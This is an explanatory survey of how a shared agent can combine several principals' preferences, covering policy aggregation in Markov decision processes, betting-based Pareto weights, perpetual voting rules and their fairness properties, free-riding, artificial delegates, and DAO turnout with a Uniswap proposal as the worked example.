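Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state, and rewards that measure how good each action is in each state. As in an ordinary Markov chain, anything that happened before the current state has no effect on these probabilities. Principals who share an agent have the same MDP except for the rewards, which differ from person to person.

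Suppose a household robot's battery is either charged or empty. When it is charged, the robot can spend an hour vacuuming, which is all Ana cares about, or watering the garden, which is all Ben cares about. Vacuuming empties the battery half the time, and watering always empties it. When the battery is empty, the robot has to recharge for an hour. If it vacuums whenever it can, it spends two-thirds of its time vacuuming and one-third recharging. If it waters whenever it can, it spends half its time watering and half recharging.

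If a policy is chosen by adding up everyone's rewards, the result depends on the arbitrary units used for each person's rewards. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) raise this objection in *Policy Aggregation*, noting that someone's behavior can reveal which policies they prefer but not the size of their units. Suppose Ana gets one point per hour of vacuuming and Ben gets one per hour of watering. Vacuuming earns 0.67 points per hour on average and watering earns 0.5, so the robot never waters. If Ben instead gets two points per hour of watering, watering earns 1 point per hour on average and the robot never vacuums, even though Ben wants exactly the same thing as before.

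### Ranking policies by volume

Rankings don't have this problem, because doubling Ben's points leaves his order of preference unchanged. In theory, each principal could rank every policy and a standard voting rule could combine the rankings. But an agent with 243 states and six actions in each has about 10¹⁸⁹ policies, even without counting those that choose at random between actions.

Alamdari and colleagues instead represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are the shares of time the agent spends taking each action in each state. For the robot, the shares for vacuuming, watering and recharging are (2/3, 0, 1/3) under the first policy and (0, 1/2, 1/2) under the second. Every other policy lies on the line between these two points. With more states and actions, the line becomes a many-dimensional shape with flat sides, called a polytope.

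A principal's average reward is the sum of each share multiplied by its reward. All the policies that a principal likes equally therefore lie on one flat slice through the body, with better policies on one side and worse ones on the other. The policy's rank is the fraction of the body's volume on the worse side. On the robot's line, volume is length, so Ana and Ben each prefer the midpoint to half of all policies. At the midpoint, the robot vacuums for a third of its hours, waters for a quarter and recharges for the rest. It can do this by choosing at random in each hour when it is charged, vacuuming with probability four-sevenths and watering otherwise.

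The result no longer depends on units, but it does depend on how the designer lists the actions. Suppose the designer counts vacuuming clockwise and vacuuming counterclockwise as two actions. The line of policies becomes a triangle, with more of its area near the vacuuming end. The policy that Ana and Ben both prefer to half of all policies now gives Ana 71% of the vacuuming she could get, up from 50%, and gives Ben 29% of the possible watering. Whoever writes the model can therefore shift the result without voting, much as an agenda setter can.

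### Fair policies and popular ones

Alamdari and colleagues used volume as a measure to adapt several voting rules to infinitely many policies. In their version of approval voting, a principal approves a policy if it is at least as good for them as a fixed fraction of all policies, such as 90%. Their version of the Borda count picks the policy with the highest sum of ranks across principals. A third rule, max-quantile, picks the policy whose lowest rank from any principal is as high as possible.

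Suppose a noisy robot has to spend every night in Ana's, Ben's or Chloe's bedroom, and each of them wants it in someone else's. A policy sets the share of nights it spends in each room, so the possible policies form a triangle. If the robot spends a share *a* of its nights in Ana's room, she likes this at least as well as a fraction (1 − *a*)² of all policies, measured by area, and that fraction is the policy's rank for her. An even split gives all three people a rank of (2/3)², or about 44%. No policy can give all three a higher rank, because at least one of them always has the robot for a third of the nights or more.

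Alamdari and colleagues proved that, however many principals there are, there is always a policy that every principal likes at least as well as 1/e (about 37%) of all policies. The proof uses the center of gravity of the body of policies. Any flat cut through that point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side, so the policy there meets the guarantee for every principal. Because this policy is chosen without using anyone's preferences, the max-quantile rule searches for a better one.

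The other rules can be much harsher on one person. In the bedroom example, the Borda count puts the robot in one person's room every night, because ranks of 1, 1 and 0 add up to more than the three ranks of 0.44 for an even split. Approval voting with a 90% threshold satisfies two people and leaves the third with the robot on at least 89% of nights. If all three wanted the robot in their room, however, the Borda count would choose the even split.

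Another rule, the proportional veto core, lets each group of principals veto a fraction of policies equal to its share of the population. Chloe is a third of the population, so she can block any policy if she prefers more than two-thirds of all policies to it. The robot can then spend at most 42% of its nights in her room. The rule protects minorities but also limits a bloc's power, since 10% of the principals can veto only a tenth of the policies by themselves.

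Finding the winner can be very hard. Under plurality, the winner is the policy that is ideal for the most principals. If certain pairs of principals each have one situation in which they want opposite actions, a policy can be ideal for a whole group only if the group contains no such pair. Finding the largest such group is a famously difficult problem. Alamdari and colleagues proved that no fast method can guarantee even a rough approximation, unless a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe are hard turns out to be easy. Approval voting is also hard in this sense when the threshold is above 87.5%. Below 37%, some policy satisfies everyone, so finding a winner is easy if volumes are available. The difficulty of the Borda count is an open question.

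These results concern the worst case, and problems of moderate size are manageable. In simulations, an agent had to prevent incidents at five warehouses but could watch only one at a time. Each warehouse could be normal, risky or having an incident, which gives 243 states. The principals cared about different warehouses and measured their losses on randomly chosen scales. With ten principals, each rule took less than ten minutes to run, although sampling half a million random policies to estimate the volumes took up to two hours. The table gives the Gini index of the principals' rewards, which is 0 if everyone does equally well and rises with inequality.

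| Rule | Five principals, one warehouse each | Ten principals, random sets of warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.063 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.103 |
| Approval, 90% threshold | 0.079 | 0.126 |
| Approval, 80% threshold | 0.123 | 0.135 |
| Highest reward for the worst-off | 0.286 | 0.213 |
| Highest total reward | 0.439 | 0.202 |

The Borda count did well here, but the principals were competing for a benefit. Plurality served one principal perfectly and ignored almost all the others. The comparison also favors the ranking rules, because Alamdari and colleagues put all rewards on a common scale before measuring inequality, while the last two rules worked with the original scales. If a larger scale means someone really has more to lose, it may be right for a rule to give them more weight.

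### Principals who expect different things

So far the principals have disagreed only about what they want, but they may also disagree about what will happen. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, ask what policy such principals should agree on. They look for a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that if one principal expects to do better under a different policy, another expects to do worse, each judging by their own beliefs.

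The agent can choose at random between policies at the start, so the pairs of expected values it can offer two principals form a convex shape. Each Pareto-optimal policy lies on the outer edge of this shape, and every point there maximizes some weighted sum:

w₁ · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · E₂[U₂]

Here U₁ is what the first principal wants, E₁ is an average taken with that principal's own probabilities, and w₁ is the weight they agreed on. Now suppose the agent will see something, o, before it acts. Each average splits into a part for every possible observation, and the sum becomes

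Σₒ ( w₁ · P₁(o) · E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂ · P₂(o) · E₂[U₂ | o] )

where P₁(o) is the probability that the first principal gave to o. The agent can choose its action separately for each observation, so it maximizes each bracket separately. In effect, it multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that they gave to what actually happened.

Suppose Ana and Ben start with equal weights, and Ana gives rain a probability of 0.9 while Ben gives it 0.3. If it rains, Ana's new weight is

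(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

and Ben's is 0.25. If they give the same forecasts for the next day and it rains again, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1. When principals share the same beliefs, the weights never change. The economist John Harsanyi had already shown that a fixed weighted sum is right in that case.

To see why both might agree to this, suppose the robot has a free afternoon tomorrow. Whatever the weather, each values the whole afternoon at 30, half of it at 20 and none at 0, the numbers Critch and Russell use for sharing a cake. After rain, giving Ana the whole afternoon is worth 0.75 × 30, or 22.5, in the weighted sum, and splitting it is worth 20, so Ana gets all of it. If it stays dry, Ben's weight rises to 0.875 and he gets all of it. Beforehand, Ana expects 0.9 × 30, or 27, and Ben expects 0.7 × 30, or 21. Both prefer this to the certain 20 they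 would get from an agent with fixed equal weights, which would always split the afternoon.

### Would the loser still accept it?

Ana and Ben have made a bet, and they can't both be right about the odds. Whatever the true probability of rain, their expected values add up to 30 under the bet and 40 if they split the afternoon. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, argue that this kind of agreement doesn't show a real improvement. They accept a change only if everyone prefers it and would still prefer it under some single shared belief. The bet fails this test because Ana gains only if rain is more than two-thirds likely and Ben only if it is less than one-third likely.

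Their test does allow deals between people with different beliefs. In one example, an inventor is 90% sure that a start-up will succeed but doesn't want to risk her own money. An investor who gives it only a 30% chance is willing to pay for half the profit. Both would still want the deal if they shared the inventor's forecast, so it doesn't depend on their disagreement. In *Pareto efficiency with different beliefs*, Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues propose a test in which everyone must prefer the change no matter whose beliefs are used to judge it. The bet fails this test too, because Ben can expect only 3 by Ana's forecast.

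These objections don't rule out an agent that learns from experience. Ana and Ben could agree on a forecast, have the robot update it as evidence comes in, and keep the weights on their wishes fixed. Ana's better forecast would then improve the robot's predictions without giving her more of its time. But they would give up the gains each expected from the other's mistake.

The principals also have to keep to the policy after one of them loses the bet. Critch and Russell say their approach could make negotiations more successful, provided the principals remain willing to uphold the contract afterwards. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell tested how the losing side would view the arrangement. Their simulated agent crossed a grid toward one of two goals. One principal wanted the first goal and believed that every move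 would succeed. The other wanted the second goal and believed that a fifth of moves would slip sideways.

When moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for the second goal, then turned toward the first after eight successful moves in a row. The second principal had given that run a probability of only 0.8⁸, or 17%. This principal's estimate of future rewards stayed high until the turn, then fell sharply. In a slippery world, the first move slipped. The first principal had considered this impossible, so that principal's weight fell permanently to zero. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a losing principal may be tempted to end the cooperation.

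Under step votes, Ben could do so by voting. Each principal has the same weight in every vote, so nothing enforces an earlier bet, and Ana has little reason to make one. A binding policy can hold people to a bet, but only if they give up the control that continuous voting offers.

People may have good reason to commit before they know who will lose. *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2024) describes two factions that must decide whether to approve a project. At some unknown time, a public signal may reveal information that would make agreement impossible. Both factions can gain by approving the project before the signal arrives.

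### Preferences that change as the agent acts

A policy chosen today may also stop matching what people want, partly because the agent's actions can change their preferences. *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences* (Parkes and Procaccia, 2013) uses the example of MoveOn, an American advocacy group with more than five million members that has to choose one cause after another. Once it has campaigned for a cause, its members' priorities change, which should affect the next choice.

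In the model, the state of the MDP is everyone's current ranking of the options, and the action is the option chosen. A policy picks an option for every possible set of rankings, so it is itself a voting rule. By choosing a policy, the members fix how the organization will respond to their opinions, so their opinions still matter after the policy is chosen.

Three causes can be ranked in six ways, so ten members can be in 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, states. If all members change their minds in the same way, we can just count how many hold each ranking, which leaves 3,003 states. Parkes and Procaccia use this shortcut to find the best policy quickly for large groups, as long as there are few causes and few types of member. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses a different model and also counts identical parties instead of tracking each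 one, but an exact solution still takes too much computation.

The designer chooses the reward that determines which policy is best. MoveOn's staff might give a reward only when the organization backs their favorite cause, and the best policy would then back it every time. Parkes and Procaccia therefore add requirements, such as always choosing a cause that beats every other in a majority vote, if there is one. But when majority preferences form a cycle, no such cause exists, and this requirement allows any choice. The staff could then pick whichever cause is most likely to win members over to their favorite.

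All this requires predicting how each type of member will react to each decision. Parkes and Procaccia assume these predictions are available and suggest that machine learning or marketing research might supply them. An organization that can predict its members' opinions this well could also manipulate them.

### What a single vote on a policy costs

Nobody can compare policies that cover hundreds of situations by reading them. Alamdari and colleagues' method instead needs each principal's rewards, which software could infer from what people do. People may then mislead the software to get a better result. A classic theorem shows that no reasonable rule for ordinary voting can fully prevent people from gaining by such manipulation. Alamdari and colleagues conjecture that the same is true of rules for choosing policies, but they expect successful manipulation to be difficult.

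*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a case in which people first do some work themselves and a robot then acts to maximize the sum of their payoffs. If enough of the total reward comes from people's own work, that work honestly reflects their preferences. Someone who pretends to prefer another task has to spend time on it, and loses more by doing so than they gain from misdirecting the robot's help. People who vote only by pressing a button give up no such reward when they misstate their preferences.

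A shorter menu would also make the choice easier. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) gives algorithms that find a small set of policies for a wide range of views on how to balance total benefit against fairness. At least one policy in the set is nearly optimal for each view. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups people with similar values and learns a policy for each group. It tests this method on simulated people in two artificial environments. But if there is only one agent, the groups still have to decide whose policy it will follow.

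Software that combines preferences can also hide the voting rule. Developers often train language models on many people's comparisons between answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the standard way of pooling these comparisons can act like a Borda count. These developers may therefore have chosen a voting rule without meaning to.

A more basic difficulty is that a policy gives an action for every state in the model, but the model may leave out events such as a fire in the corridor or a change in the law. If one of these happens, the principals need either a new vote or a person they trust to decide for them what the agent does. Even when the model is complete, the principals may regret their choice. Critch and Russell leave to future work the case in which principals keep some active control. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement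 Learning* (2026) adapts a trained policy without retraining it, which could make such revisions easier, although the principals would still have to agree on them.

### Between one vote and a vote at every step

As a compromise, people can vote on goals and let the agent work out the steps. The forty people steering a hospital robot could vote on which ward to visit first, and the robot could plan a route that doesn't change at every junction. Parkes and Procaccia make a related suggestion for software projects, whose members could vote on broad categories, such as efficiency or the user interface, that stay the same while the individual features change. Voting on goals takes less of people's time, but it leaves them no say over the means, so the robot might take the fastest route even if it goes through a room full of sleeping patients.

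Another compromise is to commit to a plan for a set number of steps. Legion used a very short version of this, with a temporary leader in control for a second at a time. Longer commitments need fewer votes but leave more time for something unexpected to happen. If each step has a 2% chance of an event that the plan doesn't cover, the chance of at least one is 18% over ten steps and 64% over fifty. The principals could agree to end the commitment early if a route is blocked or the battery is low, but they can only do this for problems they have thought of.

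Voters could also adopt a plan by majority but require a supermajority to reopen it. Dal Bó argues in *Supermajority voting rules* that this can reduce time inconsistency by favoring the existing policy, while still letting a committee change it when enough members want to. If the members choose the threshold by simple majority, they settle on the mix of commitment and flexibility that the middle voter prefers.

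In the earlier example of 60 impatient and 50 patient people, a two-thirds requirement would have saved the plan to wait for the larger reward, since 60 of the 110 votes would not have been enough to reopen it.

The same rule can protect a bad plan. *Mechanisms for the Control of Fiscal Deficits* compares three rules for government borrowing: a strict limit, no limit, and a requirement for supermajority approval. The supermajority rule is best under certain conditions. But when the governing majority is already large, bargaining for the extra votes can distort spending, and having no limit may be best.

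Low turnout is another danger. The patient minority could pass its plan only because the others hadn't voted. An organized bloc could do the same, and its opponents would then need a two-thirds majority to undo the result. Requiring a minimum turnout for long commitments would make this harder, but it could also keep the group from making any when few people vote.

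## Voting rules that remember who lost before

Suppose five principals share a robot, and at every step three want it to do X while the other two want Y. Over ten steps, majority voting gives the three all ten decisions. A proportional split would give them six and the other two four. The group could write that split into a policy, or it could keep voting at every step under a rule that takes earlier results into account.

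The computer scientist Martin Lackner introduced this approach in 2020 under the name perpetual voting. Each round is an approval vote, and the rule picks a winner using all past ballots and results but no information about later rounds. A voter wins a round if they approved the winning option. Most of the rules give more weight to voters who have lost often than to those who have won often, and the option whose supporters have the largest total weight wins.

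### Ten rounds by hand

One of the simplest rules is Perpetual PAV, named after a method called proportional approval voting. A voter who has won w rounds has a weight of 1/(w + 1), so everyone starts at 1, falls to 1/2 after one win and to 1/3 after two. If ties go to X, the five principals get these results:

| Round | Weight of each X supporter | Weight of each Y supporter | Total for X | Total for Y | Winner |
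|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | X |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | Y |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 1 | X |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | X (tie) |
| 5 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.75 | 1 | Y |
| 6 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0.75 | 0.67 | X |
| 7 | 1/5 | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.67 | Y |
| 8 | 1/5 | 1/4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | X |
| 9 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | X (tie) |
| 10 | 1/7 | 1/4 | 0.43 | 0.5 | Y |

X wins six rounds and Y wins four. Other weights can give the smaller group more than its proportional share. Under Perpetual Reset, a voter's weight rises by one after each loss and returns to 1 after a win. X and Y then alternate, so the two principals who prefer Y get as many decisions as the three who prefer X.

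### Three tests of fairness

Lackner and Maly (2021), in *Perpetual Voting*, examined how simple a rule can be and still pass three tests that Lackner had proposed.

Simple proportionality applies when each of n voters approves a single option, the same one in every round. It requires that, over n rounds, each option win as many rounds as it has supporters.

A dry spell is a run of rounds in which a particular voter never wins. A rule has bounded dry spells if their length has a limit that depends only on the number of voters.

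Independence of uncontroversial decisions means that adding a vote on which everyone agrees doesn't change the result of any other vote. Without it, someone who sets the agenda could change results by adding questions everyone agrees on. Perpetual PAV lacks this property. If the five principals first agreed unanimously to switch the robot on, they would all start the table above with a weight of 1/2. X would still win the first disputed round, but the second would be a 1 to 1 tie instead of a 2 to 1.5 win for Y. The tie would go to X, so the minority would lose a round it should have won.

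| Rule | Simple proportionality | Bounded dry spells | Independence of uncontroversial decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most approvals wins | No | No | Yes |
| Perpetual PAV | Yes | No | No |
| Perpetual Reset | No | Yes | No |
| Rotating dictator | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perpetual Consensus | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Lackner and Maly proved that a rule can pass at most one of the tests if its weights depend only on how many rounds a voter has won, or only on how many they have lost. All such rules allow dry spells of any length. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe use Perpetual PAV. For 100 rounds, Ben and Chloe want different things and Ana is happy with either, so she wins all 100 rounds while Ben and Chloe win 50 each. If Ben and Chloe then agree with each other and Ana wants something else, she loses the next 151 rounds. Perpetual Reset doesn't count old wins, so with n voters, nobody can lose more than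 2n − 3 rounds in a row, which is seven rounds for five voters.

Under the rotating dictator rule, voters take turns deciding alone. With n voters, everyone wins at least once in any n rounds, the best possible guarantee. But an option that four of five people accept can lose to one that only the fifth likes, and Lackner and Maly consider the rule unacceptable. They also show that any rule with this guarantee must sometimes ignore all but one voter per round, for arbitrarily many rounds.

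They list Perpetual Consensus as passing all three tests, though it is harder to explain to voters. Everyone starts with a weight of 1 and gains one point per round. The rule then subtracts n points, where n is the number of voters, in equal shares from the winners. Anyone whose weight is zero or below has no vote and loses no points until it is positive again. When all weights are positive and everyone agrees, each person loses one point and gains one, so the weights stay the same. For the five principals, the rule chooses X, Y, X, Y, X, after which everyone is back at 1 and the pattern repeats.

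### Guarantees for groups

Because groups seldom agree on everything, Chandak and colleagues study a guarantee that depends on how often a group's members agree. If 40% of the voters have an option they all approve in half of the rounds, they are entitled to 20% of all decisions, rounded down to a whole number of rounds. In the weaker version, proportional justified representation, a decision counts toward this share if any member of the group approves it. A rule can meet this version by spreading the wins across members, so that no single member is satisfied often. The stronger version, extended justified representation, requires at least one member to approve as many decisions as the group is entitled to.

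What a rule can guarantee depends on how much it knows in advance:

| Rule | Information needed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential Phragmén | Past and present ballots | Weaker version, for every group |
| Method of equal shares | Also the total number of rounds | Stronger version, but only for groups that agree in every round |
| Proportional approval voting | All ballots for all rounds | Stronger version, for every group |

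Sequential Phragmén treats each decision as a load of 1, shared among the voters who approve it. It picks the option that keeps the largest load on any voter as small as possible. In the first round, X would put a load of 1/3 on each of its three supporters, while Y would put 1/2 on each of its two, so X wins. A second X would raise its supporters' loads to 2/3, more than the 1/2 Y would put on its own, so Y wins next. The rule continues in the same order as Perpetual PAV and also ends at 6 to 4.

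The method of equal shares gives every voter the same budget for the whole sequence. If each of the five principals has a budget of 1, their total of 5 covers ten decisions at 0.5 each. The rule picks the option that requires the smallest payment from each supporter. X costs its three supporters 1/6 each and Y costs its two supporters 1/4 each, so X wins the first six rounds, until its supporters run out of money, and Y wins the last four. The totals are proportional, but the minority gets nothing until round seven.

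Proportional approval voting compares whole sequences of decisions. A voter who wins U rounds adds 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/U to a sequence's score. For the five principals, a 6–4 split scores 11.52, just ahead of 7–3 at 11.45 and 5–5 at 11.42. Finding the highest-scoring sequence can take an impractical amount of computation, but Chandak and colleagues show that a faster version, which improves one decision at a time, gives the same guarantees.

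An agent that must act before later ballots arrive can't use proportional approval voting. The method of equal shares is risky too. In one of the paper's examples, 70 voters want option a and 30 want option b in the first seven of ten rounds. In the last three rounds, the 70 still agree, but the 30 all want different things. The majority wins the first seven rounds and spends its whole budget. The minority still has its whole budget, but its members no longer agree on an option to spend it on. Most ways of filling the last three rounds then give those to the majority as well. Sequential Phragmén would have given the minority rounds 3 and 6, so it suits continuous steering better, even though its guarantee is weaker.

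Chandak and colleagues tested the rules on simulated voters who formed clusters of opinion. In two of the four arrangements, picking the most approved option each time left the least satisfied quarter of voters with almost nothing. The researchers also used real ballots from elections in California and Colorado. In Shasta County, California, each set of ballots covered 32 issues and 1,682 voters on average. Proportional approval voting spread satisfaction more evenly than the method the elections used, and average satisfaction was almost as high.

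Another experiment used the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should endanger when it can't avoid harming someone. The researchers trained a model of the typical answers in each of 197 countries and let the models vote on 100 dilemmas. They also trained a single model on equal numbers of answers from every country, and in 84% of the dilemmas it chose the most approved option. Pooling the answers therefore came close to majority voting, while the proportional rules satisfied countries much more equally. The researchers had deliberately generated dilemmas on which countries disagreed, so the difference would be smaller on ordinary ones.

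### How often someone has to lose

Under a proportional rule, a minority voter can still lose most rounds. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer, 2025) studies when a rule can keep every voter's losses to a negligible share of all rounds. This is impossible if two voters always want opposite things, since one of them must lose at least half the time. So the answer depends on how often voters conflict. With two options per round, the conflict number C is the largest number of rounds in which any one pair of voters has no option they both accept.

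Over T rounds, if C is small, some rule can keep everyone's losses to about √(C·T), apart from factors that grow slowly. With k options, the limit is about T^(1−1/k) · C^(1/k). No rule can do much better. For example, with 200 voters and 10,000 rounds of two options each, there are ballots in which each pair of voters conflicts at most once, yet every rule makes somebody lose at least 50 times.

Majority voting can do far worse on ballots of this kind. Suppose Ana wants the robot to go left every time. In each round, two new people insist on going right, and everyone else accepts either direction. No two people conflict more than once, but the robot always goes right and Ana loses every round. Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that somebody may still lose half the rounds under any rule that always favors whoever has lost most.

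Raising weights gradually gives a better result. A voter's weight grows by a small percentage after each loss, and the rule picks the option that increases the total weight least. With two options and few conflicts, nobody's losses grow faster than about T^(2/3). This is worse than the square-root limit, but the proof of that limit gives no practical way to reach it.

These guarantees suit a crowd whose members usually don't mind which corridor the robot takes. They don't help the two principals who always want Y, because those two disagree with the other three in every round.

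### Voters who don't turn up

The proofs generally assume that everyone votes every time. The simplest way to handle absent voters is to treat them as approving nothing, but the rule then counts them as having lost. Under Perpetual Consensus, a voter who misses the first ten rounds returns with a weight of 11. A bloc could exploit this by skipping minor votes and returning together for the one it cares about.

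In *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025) simulated the effects of voter absence and tested a remedy. In each of 100 runs, a majority of 14 voters and a minority of 6 made 50 decisions with five options each. Every option had five features, such as cost or efficiency. Each voter gave these features different weights and approved the options that scored above a threshold, usually about two of the five.

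The researchers compared full turnout, partial turnout, and partial turnout with artificial delegates. An artificial delegate is a program that votes on behalf of one absent person. It uses the person's past ballots to estimate how much they care about each feature and their approval threshold, then approves the options it predicts they would approve.

Without delegates, voters' absences made results less fair on every measure under Perpetual Consensus and Perpetual Quota, a rule that favors voters who have won less than their expected share. Under sequential Phragmén, voters went longer without winning, but influence became more equal. Picking the most approved option sometimes became fairer, probably because the minority could win when many majority voters were away.

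With delegates, fairness was usually close to its level under full turnout and stayed fairly stable until voters were absent more than half the time. It then declined, partly because the delegates had too few ballots to learn from.

The simulation was an easy test for the delegates. They modeled people as scoring options by a weighted sum of features, which is exactly how the simulated voters scored them. Those voters also never changed their minds, and both groups were about equally likely to be absent. Personal AI voters for real people would have to handle changing opinions and absences that are not random. To check whether delegates distorted decisions, Shah and colleagues counted a result as faithful if it matched the outcome under either full or partial turnout. This check is lenient because the partial-turnout outcome may itself be the distortion that delegates are meant to correct.

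### Losing on purpose

Voters who do turn up can also pretend to have lost. Suppose four principals use Perpetual PAV, and all of them want the robot to recharge first. After that, Ana and Ben want it to vacuum, Chloe and Dev want it to water the garden, and ties go to watering. If everyone votes honestly, each has a weight of 1/2 after the first vote, so the second vote is a tie and the robot waters the garden. But if Ana votes against recharging, recharging still wins 3 to 1, and she keeps her weight of 1. Vacuuming then wins by 1.5 to 1, and Ana gets both things she wanted.

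Lackner, Maly and Nardi (2023), in *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions*, call this free-riding. They studied two large families of rules, which include Perpetual PAV and rules that favor the worst-off voter, and found that free-riding can benefit a voter under every rule in both families except the one that picks the most approved option each time. A rule that compensates losers has to identify them from their ballots, so some people can gain by misreporting what they want.

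Free-riding can also backfire, because a change in one voter's weight can alter several later results. Lackner and colleagues simulated 1,000 elections with 20 voters and 20 issues and looked at cases where free-riding on one issue changed how often the voter won. On average, it made the voter worse off in 3.7% of these cases under Perpetual PAV and 17.2% under a rule that always tries to help the worst-off voter first. They consider this risk large enough to reduce the temptation to free-ride, but 3.7% seems unlikely to deter many people.

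Uncertainty may be a better deterrent. A free-rider has to know that the popular option will win without their vote, and can't predict the full effect without knowing how everyone will vote later. A public running tally makes it possible to know whether the popular option will win. But if three of the four principals backed the same alternative, each relying on the others to vote for recharging, the robot would not recharge at all.

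*Online Temporal Voting* (Borodin and Lueger, 2026) shows that under sequential Phragmén and the method of equal shares, a voter can't gain in the current round by lying. Any benefit has to come later, so people who care mainly about the next step have little reason to free-ride. The paper also proves that the rotating dictator can't be manipulated and is nearly proportional over many rounds, because a group with 40% of the voters gets 40% of the turns. In the simulations by Chandak and colleagues, however, the same rule gave the lowest average satisfaction.

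Researchers disagree about whether a fully proportional rule could be just as safe. Chandak and colleagues say an earlier impossibility theorem rules it out, while Borodin and Lueger treat the impossibility as an unproved conjecture for sequences of votes.

### Taking turns with a single agent

Counting wins measures benefit well if each decision has value on its own, like a choice of restaurant. But many of an agent's steps have value only if the agent completes the whole plan.

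Suppose the robot is in the middle of a corridor, with ward X five steps to the left and ward Y five steps to the right. Three principals need a delivery to ward X and two need one to ward Y, and each approves only steps toward their own ward. Under majority voting, the robot reaches ward X in five steps. Under Perpetual PAV, it follows the sequence in the first table and keeps turning around. After ten steps, the three principals have won six rounds and the other two have won four, in exact proportion to their numbers, but the robot is only two steps from where it started and has delivered nothing.

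If the voting continues in the same way, the robot reaches ward X at step 19. It could have gone straight to ward X and then to ward Y, finishing both deliveries by step 15. Even if it had gone to ward Y first, the three principals would have received their delivery four steps sooner. In this case, taking turns at every step is worse for everyone than letting either group go first.

The two principals could help by approving the steps toward ward X, but the rule would count each of those steps as a win for them. After the delivery, all five principals would have the same weight, so the two would have earned no priority for the next trip. If they voted against the steps instead, they would gain enough weight by the second round to turn the robot around. They could preserve their weight by abstaining until the robot arrives, but both would have to abstain.

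The method of equal shares does better in this example because X wins the first six rounds, enough for the robot to reach ward X. The minority then has to trust that voting will continue for the promised number of rounds, which an open crowd can seldom guarantee.

A more reliable solution is to vote on whole deliveries and apply the weights between them. Over ten deliveries, Perpetual PAV would send the robot to ward X six times and ward Y four times, and the robot would complete every trip. The principals would have to agree on what counts as one delivery. Counting each delivery as one win is crude if some take much longer or matter much more than others. Chandak and colleagues mention two possible extensions of their model, weighting decisions by importance and allowing for links between decisions.

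If there is only one delivery, there is no later round in which to compensate the losers. The principals could still hold a single lottery that gives ward Y a 40% chance. The robot could then carry out the whole plan, whereas Twitch Plays Pokémon held a new lottery for every move.

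## Turnout and voting power in decentralized autonomous organizations

Rules that compensate people for past losses work best when everyone keeps voting. DAOs are a good place to see whether people keep voting, because their members steer shared software and money through a long series of binding votes. DL News, a crypto news site, reported that DAOs controlled almost $16 billion in reserves in 2025. The voting records are public, so anyone can check which addresses voted and with how many tokens, but one person can control several addresses.

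### One proposal from forum to execution

Uniswap is software that lets people swap crypto assets without a broker. Liquidity providers deposit the assets in shared pools and earn a fee on every trade. On November 10, 2025, Uniswap Labs (2025), the company behind the software, published a plan to take part of that fee. *UNIfication Proposal* (Adams, Ng and Walsh, 2025) presented the plan on the DAO's forum on behalf of the company and the Uniswap Foundation. In one older type of pool, the providers' fee would fall from 0.3% of each trade to 0.25%. The other 0.05% would go toward permanently destroying some of the DAO's governance tokens, called UNI, making the rest scarcer.

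The next stage was a "temperature check", a nonbinding poll of support. The Uniswap Foundation describes it as a five-day vote that needs a majority and at least 10 million yes votes. A binding vote follows on the blockchain. Under Uniswap's current rules, only someone with at least 1 million votes can start one. The proposal contains the code that will run if it passes, so voters can inspect what they are approving. In the *UNIfication Proposal* thread, the governance team of L2BEAT, a research group, said it had compared this code with the published plan before voting yes.

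The binding vote ran from December 19 to December 25. The Block's *Uniswap governance passes major 'UNIfication' proposal; 100 million token burn imminent* (2025) reports more than 125 million votes in favor and 742 against. The code was then held in a timelock, a compulsory two-day delay, after which anyone could trigger it. The delay lets members look for mistakes, but as Madhwal and colleagues point out, this helps only if somebody can stop the code from running. The process took about 47 days from first publication to the end of the timelock.

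Uniswap also requires at least 40 million yes votes for a proposal to pass. This minimum, called a quorum, is meant to stop a handful of people from deciding while everyone else is away. *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer, 2022) lists UNI's total supply as 1 billion tokens, so the quorum is 4% of the supply. The fee proposal drew votes equal to about 12.5% of the supply.

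Before UNI holders can vote, they must delegate their votes to themselves or someone else. ENS, a DAO that runs a naming system for blockchain addresses, has the same requirement. In *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs*, Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2023) found that on an average day, almost 30% of the votes in ENS came from accounts with no voting power. They suspect that many of these voters didn't know they had to delegate to themselves first.

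### How many people vote

Madhwal and colleagues collected data on DAOs in October 2026 and could measure turnout in 50 of them. For each DAO, they averaged the votes cast on up to 20 recent proposals and divided by the total supply of tokens. Median turnout was 4.3%, and the mean was higher, at 9.4%, because a few DAOs had much higher turnout.

They also compared the average number of addresses that voted with the number of registered delegates, and found a median participation rate of 3.2% across DAOs. The two medians are similar, although the first is based on tokens and the second on voters. Even when very few delegates vote, their votes can represent a large share of a DAO's tokens if they are the largest delegates.

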